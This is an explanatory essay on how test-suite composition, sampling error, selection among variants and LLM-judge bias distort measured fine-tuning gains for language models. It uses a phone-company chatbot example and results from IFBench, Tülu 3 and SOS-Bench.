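Getting the proportions of a test set wrong sometimes has little effect on the measured difference between models. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, under three weightings: equal weight for each subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and led the second-best, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, by 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 points. The science subjects were harder for both models, so the weighting changed their scores more than the difference between them. But every weighting included every subject, and all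 the questions were multiple choice. An error too small to matter for a ten-point lead could also cancel out a typical gain from fine-tuning.

### Reweighting and missing slices

If a suite has the wrong proportions, the evaluator can calculate the gain on each slice and average the results using the target shares $p_k$ as weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Truong and colleagues made a similar correction in their persona experiment. They had discarded rewrites that lost information, which could have left too many easy questions, so they sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels and restored each level's original weight.

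Reweighting reduces precision. Suppose the phone company's suite has 400 letters and 100 questions about paying. Among customers who want one of these two things, the correct weights are 4/7 and 3/7, so the 100 questions determine almost half of the result. If scores vary equally within both slices, the 500 prompts give only as much precision as about 377 prompts in the right proportions.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind a score weighted for deployment. One is that every kind of request in the target population can also occur in the test. Another is that scores within each kind follow the same distribution in both. Filtered benchmarks can easily violate the second assumption. If the suite's letters are all long and difficult while customers mostly want short ones, the gain on the suite's letters, $d_k'$, may differ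 from the gain on customers' letters, $d_k$. The total error is then

$$\text{error} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, d_k + \sum_k q_k\,(d_k' - d_k)$$

and reweighting removes only the first sum. Finer slices can help, but only if the evaluator knows which differences matter. Suh and Chang's classifier could still tell chat logs apart after the researchers had matched them on intent, topic and length, so some differences will probably remain within any practical set of slices.

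Reweighting can't estimate the gain on a slice that has no prompts. In the example, the two covered slices contribute $0.4 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 5.2$ points to the target gain. Dividing by their combined share of 0.7 gives 7.4 points, which is the correct gain for the 70% of customers in those slices. Reporting it for all customers would assume that the method helps just as much with photographs and tools.

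Without that assumption, the evaluator can only give a range. If the gain on each missing slice lies somewhere between $L$ and $U$, and $C$ is the suite's coverage, then

$$\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{suite}} p_k d_k + (1-C)\,L \;\le\; G_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{suite}} p_k d_k + (1-C)\,U$$

With limits of −20 and 20 points, the missing 30% of requests could subtract or add up to 6 points, so the target gain lies between −0.8 and 11.2. The company therefore can't be sure that the method helps. But the overall effect would be negative only if the average gain on the missing slices were below −17.3 points, and someone who knows how the method works may consider such a large loss very unlikely.

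Testing enough photographed bills to establish that the gain on them is zero would narrow the range to between 3.2 and 7.2 points, which would settle whether the method helps. Testing more letters would not narrow the range.

The limits need a justification, because the range is only as reliable as they are. A win rate can in principle change by as much as 100 points, and limits that wide would give a range from −24.8 to 35.2. Researchers who apply trial results from one population to another face the same choice. In one simulation in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026), bounds that assumed only that outcomes fall within a limited range always contained the true effect, but they were more than five times as wide as bounds that also limited how much the two populations could differ.

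### How much chance adds

A suite's result also depends on which prompts of each kind happen to be in it. For prompts that each give a win or a loss, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a win rate $W$ on $n$ prompts as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 5.6 points for MT-Bench's 80 questions, 2.2 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 1.8 points for AlpacaEval's 805. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, at 11, 4.4 and 3.5 points respectively.

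If the phone company adds prompts in the old proportions, the margin of error narrows around 8.8 points rather than 4.6. In the same simulation study, when effects differed between the trial and the target population, about half of the conventional confidence intervals from trials with 200 participants contained the true effect in the target population. With 5,000 participants, fewer than a tenth did, because the intervals were narrower around the wrong value.

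**Near-duplicates.** The formula assumes that prompts are independent. If a suite contains ten versions of the same complaint, a model that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand several others, so the tenth version adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With groups of $m$ related prompts and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores within a group, the effective number of prompts is

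$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 500 prompts in groups of ten, even a correlation of 0.1 within groups reduces the effective sample size to about 263 independent prompts and raises the standard error at a 50% win rate from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

Miller used Anthropic models to measure how much related questions increase the standard error. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. The same problem arises when a test rewrites each prompt in several styles or dialects, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition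 Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its margins of error by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

**Comparing models on the same prompts.** Pairing makes a comparison of two models more precise, just as it does for two wordings of the same request. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. On 805 prompts at win rates near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points if the models answer separate sets of prompts. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.8.

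Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores for a very large number of model pairs. On many tests, this error was about as large as the standard error of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of around 0.5 between the two models' scores. By this rule of thumb, a 2-point gain on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts could easily be due to chance.

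Averaging several answers to each prompt can reduce the error further, because much of it comes from randomness in the models' answers. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must typically reach about 11 points to be significant if the comparison ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and between 2 and 4 points if it also averages answers.

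Pairing works especially well for two versions of one model, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. With pairing alone, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. Also averaging the scores over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. The phone company could use both techniques to measure its 8.8 points very precisely, but neither would bring the figure closer to 4.6.

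### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers usually test several variants of a method, with different learning rates, training sets and stopping points, and keep the one with the highest score. That score is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how good the variant is. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

Suppose ten variants of a method are equally good, with true win rates of 50%. On 805 prompts, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 2.7 points too high. With 80 prompts, it would be about 8.6 points too high. A paper that reports only the best score would present this error as a gain.

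The ten scores are not really independent if all variants answer the same prompts. A prompt set that happens to be easy raises all the scores and doesn't help to decide which variant wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this common error from the part that differs between variants. For equally good variants, the average inflation is

$$\text{inflation} = \kappa_K \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

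where $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two variants and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 variants, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation in the example from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's measured lead over their average is real. If their true quality has standard deviation $s$ and their separate errors have standard deviation $e$, the real part is on average $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the lead. With $s$ at 1 point and $e$ at 1.8 points, about a quarter of the lead would remain on fresh prompts.

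To test this effect on Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is unremarkable given margins of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the higher rating would have moved up several places without improving its model. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

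On public leaderboards, the inflation is often smaller than in the ten-variant example. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's prompts and ranking the models again. For AlpacaEval 2.0, this lowers the top score among 208 models from 77.83 to 77.29. For WildBench, the correction is only about 0.1 points. Most of the models are much too weak to finish first by luck, so the number of entries matters less than the number of close competitors. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 models are close to the top, the correction is 3.9 points.

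Variants from a single fine-tuning project are usually more alike than models on a leaderboard, so the ten-variant example may describe them better. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many prompts.

### Repeated tuning on the same suite

Choosing once among ten variants is a mild form of selection. Developers often look at the results, change the method and test it again on the same prompts, so the test suite shapes the method. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best score found in such a search shows only which variant did best on those prompts. A claim about the method requires an estimate of how well the same process of tuning and choosing would perform on fresh prompts.

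Hu and Tang measured how much a small test set inflates scores, using models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of items. The researchers also scored the results on 600 items not used for selection. The final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on the separate items when selection used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. After the first round, most of the proposed versions were worse than the current one, so there were many chances for a worse version to score higher by luck.

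These experiments changed the instructions rather than the models, but the same problem arises when developers choose a training set or stopping point by its score. Testing on unused items can remove the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 such items, the estimated gain was right on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The fresh items came from the same datasets as the items used for selection. Such a test can show whether developers have fitted a method to particular prompts, but not whether they have fitted it to particular kinds of prompt. If the phone company tunes its chatbot on 500 letters and tests it on 500 new ones, it may find the full gain on the new letters and still get none on photographed bills.

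Selection can favor the common kinds in a suite even if chance plays no part. Suppose developers try many variants whose true gains vary independently and by equal amounts on each slice. If they always choose the variant with the highest suite gain, then for each point they add to the suite gain, the target gain rises on average by

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sum_k q_k^2}$$

points. With the phone company's shares, this is $0.38/0.68$, or 0.56. Tuning that adds 5 points on the suite would therefore give customers about 2.8 points. If the gains on all slices rose and fell together, customers would get the full 5 points. The fraction is also 1 if the suite has the same proportions as the target population.

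A narrow test suite can overstate or understate a method's gain when it isn't used to choose between variants of the method. Tuning on the suite pushes the error toward overstatement, because it favors variants that do especially well on the suite's most common kinds of prompts.

Training on data that resembles the test also inflates the measured gain. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with increasing amounts of Chatbot Arena data while keeping the training budget fixed. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit for other tasks was limited. The models had improved on Arena-style prompts, but the size of that gain was a poor guide to their performance elsewhere.

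### Why more varied prompts do not cure judge bias

All the errors so far can occur even with a perfect judge, but LLM judges also make mistakes. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three known influences on their verdicts that are unrelated to quality: the order of the answers, their length, and whether the answer comes from a model in the judge's own family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

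Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what such mistakes do to a score. Consider a judge that marks each answer as good or bad. It accepts a share $a$ of the good answers and rejects a share $b$ of the bad ones. If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, the expected score is

$$E[\text{score}] = (a + b - 1)\,\theta + (1 - b)$$

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If fine-tuning raises the true share of good answers from 50% to 60%, the score rises only from 60% to 66%. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models thus understates the gain.

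It is more dangerous when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes longer answers, and the judge rejects only 60% of the bad ones because of their length. If the true share of good answers falls from 50% to 45%, the score still rises from 60% to 62.5%, and the company would adopt a method that made its chatbot worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in practice. Mistral Large judged answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The sum $a+b-1$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't distinguish good answers from bad. On biology questions, the sum was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw scores favored the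 less accurate model by 4.6 points.

Prompts from new slices don't correct this, because the judge can favor long answers about photographed bills just as it favors long letters. If the judge adds $c_k$ points to the measured gain on slice $k$, the total error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, d_k + \sum_k q_k c_k$$

Suppose the judge adds 3 points on every slice. The phone company would then measure the following gains:

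| | Perfect judge | Judge that adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Suite with the customers' proportions | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Narrow suite | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The company gets the right answer only if it fixes both problems. They can also interact, because a judge may be less reliable on some kinds of request. Adding more of those requests would raise the average bias, even if they made the suite more representative, while adding prompts that the judge handles well would lower it.

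Adding prompts doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues correct the score by having people label a sample of the judged answers, which provides estimates of $a$ and $b$. With unlimited test prompts, the remaining uncertainty depends entirely on these human labels. In one of their examples, narrowing the 95% interval to 10 points takes about 200 labeled answers, even with unlimited prompts.

An evaluator can test whether a measured gain depends on the judge by replacing the judge and keeping the same prompts and answers. Any change in the gain then comes from the scoring. If the gain stays the same, the judges may still share a bias, and the result is still an average over the test suite's mix of requests.

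## Fine-tuning results checked on other prompts

To measure how much of a gain depends on the choice of prompts, an evaluator has to change the prompts and keep the scoring the same. Few published fine-tuning experiments do exactly that. The closest ones use tests that a program can score, and in several of them a large gain shrinks or disappears on new prompts.

### What papers on new methods report

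Papers on fine-tuning methods often leave checks on other prompts out of their main results. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on training methods and datasets and notes which reported only scores from LLM judges. One of the nine papers from 2022 and 2023 did so, as did seven of the ten from 2024. The list is not a random sample and covers only each paper's main text, so some researchers may have put other tests in an appendix. In their abstracts, researchers who relied on such scores still claimed general benefits such as better reasoning, more accurate answers and less harm.

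Reporting several chat benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard all consist of typed English requests scored by LLM judges. A method that mainly makes answers longer and more polished may raise all three scores.

IFEval needs no judge, because a program checks whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, but developers also train their models for it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that most developers publish an IFEval score, and that many describe in their technical reports how they improved their models' ability to follow precise instructions, usually with synthetic training data. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B combined synthetic requests with IFEval's own types of instruction. A model trained this way has practiced every type of instruction in the test, even if it has never seen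 the test prompts.

### New instructions with the same scoring

IFEval has 25 types of instruction, called constraints, such as limiting the number of sentences or requiring a certain keyword. Pyatkin and colleagues built a second test, IFBench, from 58 new types, such as using at least a given number of pronouns or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached these constraints to unpublished user requests from WildChat, and people checked that each request and constraint made sense together. IFBench has 300 prompts, which a program scores in the same way as IFEval's.

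In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, concluded that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than the general skill of following instructions. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because IFBench deliberately includes difficult constraints. A model trained for neither test would probably also score lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

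Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, none of which appear in either test, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that gave a reward for each constraint an answer met. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's open model Tülu 3, had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

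| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

In their introduction, the researchers report that the IFBench score rose from 28.9 to 45.9. The first figure belongs to the finished Tülu 3 model, which was not the starting point. Their tables list the second as a Qwen model's score, so it is probably a mistake.

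Scores rose by 19.1 points on IFBench, compared with 11.1 on IFEval, so training on a wide range of constraints helped with new ones. The improvement was uneven, with scores rising from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about word choice but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting tasks. If IFBench had contained more counting tasks, the same training would have looked less effective, as the error formula in the previous section predicts.

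In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues always trained on the 29 new types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest when they added all 25, but the number added made much less difference to the IFBench score, so practice on IFEval's constraints mostly helped with those same constraints. Difficulty can't explain this result, because each test's scores are compared only with other scores on the same test.

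Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones. They used the same prompts and constraints for both methods and checked the answers with the same programs.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 | 8.9 |
| | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 | 3.4 |
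| After an earlier round of DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 | 10.0 |
| | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 | 1.3 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, and the researchers describe it as consistently better. A paper that reported only IFEval would have shown a decisive win, but neither of GRPO's leads on IFBench's new constraints is clearly more than chance, because a single model's score on the 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

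IFBench's greater difficulty may not be the only reason GRPO's lead is smaller there than on IFEval, because the lead shrinks on two different scales. Starting from the DPO model, GRPO eliminated about half of the remaining failures on IFEval and about 2% of those on IFBench. It increased successes by 13% on IFEval and 4% on IFBench, in relative terms. The comparison is less precise on IFBench, where both models fail most of the time. The result also applies only to this amount of training, since the full training recipe reached 44.6 on IFBench with GRPO.

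Smaller changes to the constraints also matter. In one experiment, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did worse than a model trained on the tested range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the tested one, did about as well as the second or better. Changing only the numbers in familiar instructions can therefore reveal some overfitting.

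IFEval scores fell the most when the whole category of length limits or of keywords was left out of training, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format made almost no difference. Models can apparently learn some skills from training on related constraints but not others, and it is hard to know which before testing.

**One message or several.** The phone customer might ask for a letter of at most 100 words in one message, or ask for the letter first and then ask the model to cut it to 100 words. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-message requests, one on requests spread over several messages, and one on a mixture, then tested all three on both kinds.

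| Training requests | IFEval constraints, one message | IFEval constraints, later message | IFBench constraints, one message | IFBench constraints, later message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 89.1 | 85.2 | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Several messages | 81.5 | 90.2 | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 72.9 |

With IFEval's constraints, each specialized model scored highest on its own form of request. The single-message model led the later-message model by 7.6 points on single messages but trailed it by 5.0 on later ones, so an evaluator who tested only one form would have preferred the model specialized in it. With IFBench's constraints, the mixture scored highest on both forms. It led by 8.9 points on single messages, a result that testing with IFEval alone would have missed, since the mixture was 2.5 points behind on single messages with IFEval's constraints.

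### Tests set aside before development

IFBench appeared after developers had already tuned many models on IFEval. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) prepared for this problem in advance by using two sets of tests. They used the development set to choose training data, methods and settings, and didn't look at scores on the unseen set until they had finished developing the models. They also searched their training data for overlap with the benchmarks and removed it.

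The two sets cover the same skills with different prompts. For following precise instructions, for example, the development test is IFEval and the unseen test is IFEval-OOD, which has 52 new types of constraint and resembles the later IFBench. The team also designed the unseen tests to be closer to ordinary use, so most explain the task in plain instructions and don't begin with solved examples.

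The table shows the change in scores, in points, from the supervised fine-tuned model to the final model. Between the two, the team applied DPO and then reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

| Skill | Development test | Unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
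| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | | | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains persisted on the unseen tests, and for the larger model they were even bigger. The averages support Lambert and colleagues' conclusion that their procedure generalizes well, but gains in individual skills often differed between the seen and unseen tests. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.3 points on one mathematics test and almost nothing on the other. More than half of its average unseen gain came from coding, where it gained 9.4 points, or about 14 of 148 tasks.

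The researchers also write that the later training stages improved coding on the unseen test but not on the development test. This is true of the larger model, but the smaller one's score on the unseen test fell from 11.5% to 7.4%, a loss of about six tasks.

The mathematics result may have more to do with format than with mathematical ability. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, so using it helped the models on that test. After training, they also used LaTeX on the DeepMind problems, which didn't require it. According to Lambert and colleagues, this often interfered with the models' reasoning and kept the scoring program from finding the answer, which lowered their scores.

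The team could also check individual decisions by leaving out part of the supervised training data and testing again. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

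The persona data are synthetic examples built around invented characters, and some of the examples are designed to teach models to follow precise instructions. Including these data raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but did not improve the score on the new constraints. Including the mathematics data added 8.0 points on the development test and 9.0 on the unseen one, so that decision was sound on both.

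IFEval-OOD is hard, and the data's effect is harder to see in a model that fails more than 80% of the time. But the test can detect improvement, because the same model's score rose from 17.6 to 23.9 after DPO. The persona data probably taught the model IFEval's constraints and little else about following instructions. Lambert and colleagues likewise conclude that their choice of data overfit to the development test for this skill.

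The development tests included AlpacaEval 2. For the unseen set, the team built HREF, a chat benchmark with prompts by professional writers for eleven kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarizing, rewriting and answering questions about a text. Both benchmarks measure a model's win rate against a fixed reference model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5 | 32.7 |
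| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2 | 38.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4 | 45.6 |

Both Tülu models clearly beat their Llama counterparts on AlpacaEval but lost to them on HREF. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks contain different mixes of requests and that skill at some kinds of request doesn't carry over to others. HREF's breakdown by task somewhat supports this, because the larger Tülu model won on five of the eleven task types and lost on the rest.

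HREF differs from AlpacaEval in more than its prompts. Its judge for most tasks is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and its reference model is also a Llama. LLM judges tend to favor answers from their own family, so HREF may overrate the Llama models. In a check against human judgments, the scoring procedure agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67%). That makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule out a small bias toward one family. Scoring the HREF answers with AlpacaEval's judge as well would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judge.

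Selection may also have contributed. The team saw AlpacaEval scores throughout development and could favor choices that raised them, while Llama's developers may have paid less attention to the benchmark.

An unseen set can reveal problems only in the areas it covers. Tülu 3 had no unseen test for safety and focused on English text. The same people drew up the list of skills for both sets, so any kind of request they overlooked, such as reading a photographed phone bill, would have been missing from both.

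### When chat scores rise and other scores don't

Feuer and colleagues compared chat scores with results on SOS-Bench, their much larger collection of tests with known answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They applied DPO with UltraFeedback preference data to three versions of Llama-3-8B, each of which had gone through supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset.

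| Supervised training data | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score. Safety improved by five points, while world knowledge fell by 1.8. The 1.9-point gain in instruction following is within the 3.4-point margin of error. That margin is for a single score, but even a paired comparison would probably not make a gain of this size convincing. World knowledge fell for all three models, each time by more than the 0.5-point margin of error.

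DPO seems to bring some gains in safety and a small loss of knowledge on the other tests. It would look like a large general improvement if Arena-Hard were the only test.

The choice of test also affects which method looks best. Feuer and colleagues repeated the experiment on the UltraChat model with four other preference optimization methods:

| Method | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
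|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 |

The order on Arena-Hard is almost the reverse of the order on instruction following and on world knowledge (Spearman correlation of −0.9 for both). IPO had the best chat score and the worst score on both of these measures, but it was also the safest. The choice of method would therefore depend on the benchmark, although five models are too few to establish a general rule and the differences in instruction following are mostly within the margin of error. Some scores also differ between the two tables. DPO's safety score is 48.5 in the first and 46.8 in the second, and the starting model's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 in one and 4.4 in the other.

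SOS-Bench is also unbalanced. Of its 152,380 items, about 85% concern safety and only 740 test instruction following. More than half of its world-knowledge items are multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Hardly any items resemble a request for a letter to a phone company. If DPO made the Magpie model much better at such letters, its SOS-Bench score would barely change, so a flat score doesn't prove that the gain on Arena-Hard is spurious.

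Prompt format can also change scores on tests with known answers, even when ability stays the same. Chat models are trained with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and the format of these markers differs between models. Feuer and colleagues tested one fine-tuned Mistral model with three formats, and its average scores on LiveBench, a collection of tests with known answers, were 14.1, 11.8 and 3.8. These differences are larger than most effects of DPO in the tables above. An evaluator should check that a new test uses the right format before concluding that a method has failed to generalize.

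The subject of the training data also does not reliably predict where gains will appear. A model trained on Replete Coder, a dataset of 2.8 million examples, mostly for programming, scored only 5.3% on coding tests, while one trained on Bagel, a general dataset of 4 million examples, scored 18.6%. A model trained on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, scored 12.6% on coding and 3.3% on mathematics. The margins of error on coding are wide, up to seven points, but an evaluator who tested each model only on its own subject would have missed some of the larger effects.

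### Prompts or judge?

Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench differ in their scoring as well as their prompts, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that Arena-Hard's prompts are the cause. Feuer and colleagues tried to separate the two factors by replacing Arena-Hard's filtered questions with ones from popular, non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, while keeping an LLM judge. This had little effect on the ranking of models, less than changing the judge's instructions or the reference model did. They infer that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject of the question.

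This is good evidence that something other than subject matter drives the ranking. Prompts could still matter, since the Reddit questions are also typed English requests that a model can answer in a few paragraphs. Photos of bills or requests spread over several messages would have been a harder test. The ranking can also stay the same while the size of each model's lead changes a lot.

Another experiment points more directly to the judge. The researchers took the answers of the Magpie model after DPO and altered them in one way at a time, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them against the same reference answers as before:

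| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with few different words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong in each answer | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating | 96% |

The prompts stayed the same, so the losses come from how the judge weighs each fault. Some of the penalties are reasonable, since people would also dislike sarcastic answers and shortening an answer can remove something useful. But a letter with the wrong cancellation date is worse than a terse letter with the right one, and the judge's scores suggest the opposite order. If DPO mainly taught the Magpie model to write full, polished answers, much of its 22.8-point gain could come from the judge's preference for such answers.

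The judge can't account for all of the disagreement, because people's votes also differ from the results of tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues calculated how closely four benchmarks agreed on eight leading models. HELM, like LiveBench, is a collection of tests with known answers.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
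| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Chatbot Arena has no LLM judge, but its results correlate much less with LiveBench and HELM than those two correlate with each other. Its visitors may make different requests from those in the two benchmarks, or they may reward style as LLM judges do. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight models. A measured value of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9, and 0.81 with one as low as 0.25.

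**Training on Chatbot Arena's conversations.** The experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier leaves the same question open. These are their full results for a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference model:

| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
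| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Almost three quarters of the gain came with the first 30%. A developer with a moderate amount of this data can therefore gain far more on Arena-Hard than most papers on new methods report. The researchers tried only three mixtures and didn't tune any settings, so they regard the gain as a lower bound on what large companies could achieve.

Singh and colleagues infer from the flat MMLU scores that the gain is highly specific to Chatbot Arena. MMLU is a weak test of this claim because it consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, many of which a model learns in pretraining. Its score may stay flat even if fine-tuning makes a model better at all kinds of chat. During the development of Tülu 3, for example, DPO raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 but added only 2.8 points on MMLU. A better check would use the same judge on chat prompts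 from a different source, such as WildBench. If the win rate rose much less there, the gain would be specific to Chatbot Arena's requests, but if it rose as much, the training would have taught a general skill or a style that the judge rates highly.

LLM judges sometimes reveal a problem that a program misses. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on precise instructions, its score on IFEval, which is graded by a program, rose to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, which is graded by an LLM, fell by more than a third. One answer shows why. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem.

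The program had rewarded answers only for meeting the constraints. When GPT-4.1 rated how well answers fulfilled the underlying requests, it preferred the model from before this training. A phone customer who asked the trained model for a letter that mentions "refund" three times would get the word three times but perhaps not a usable letter.

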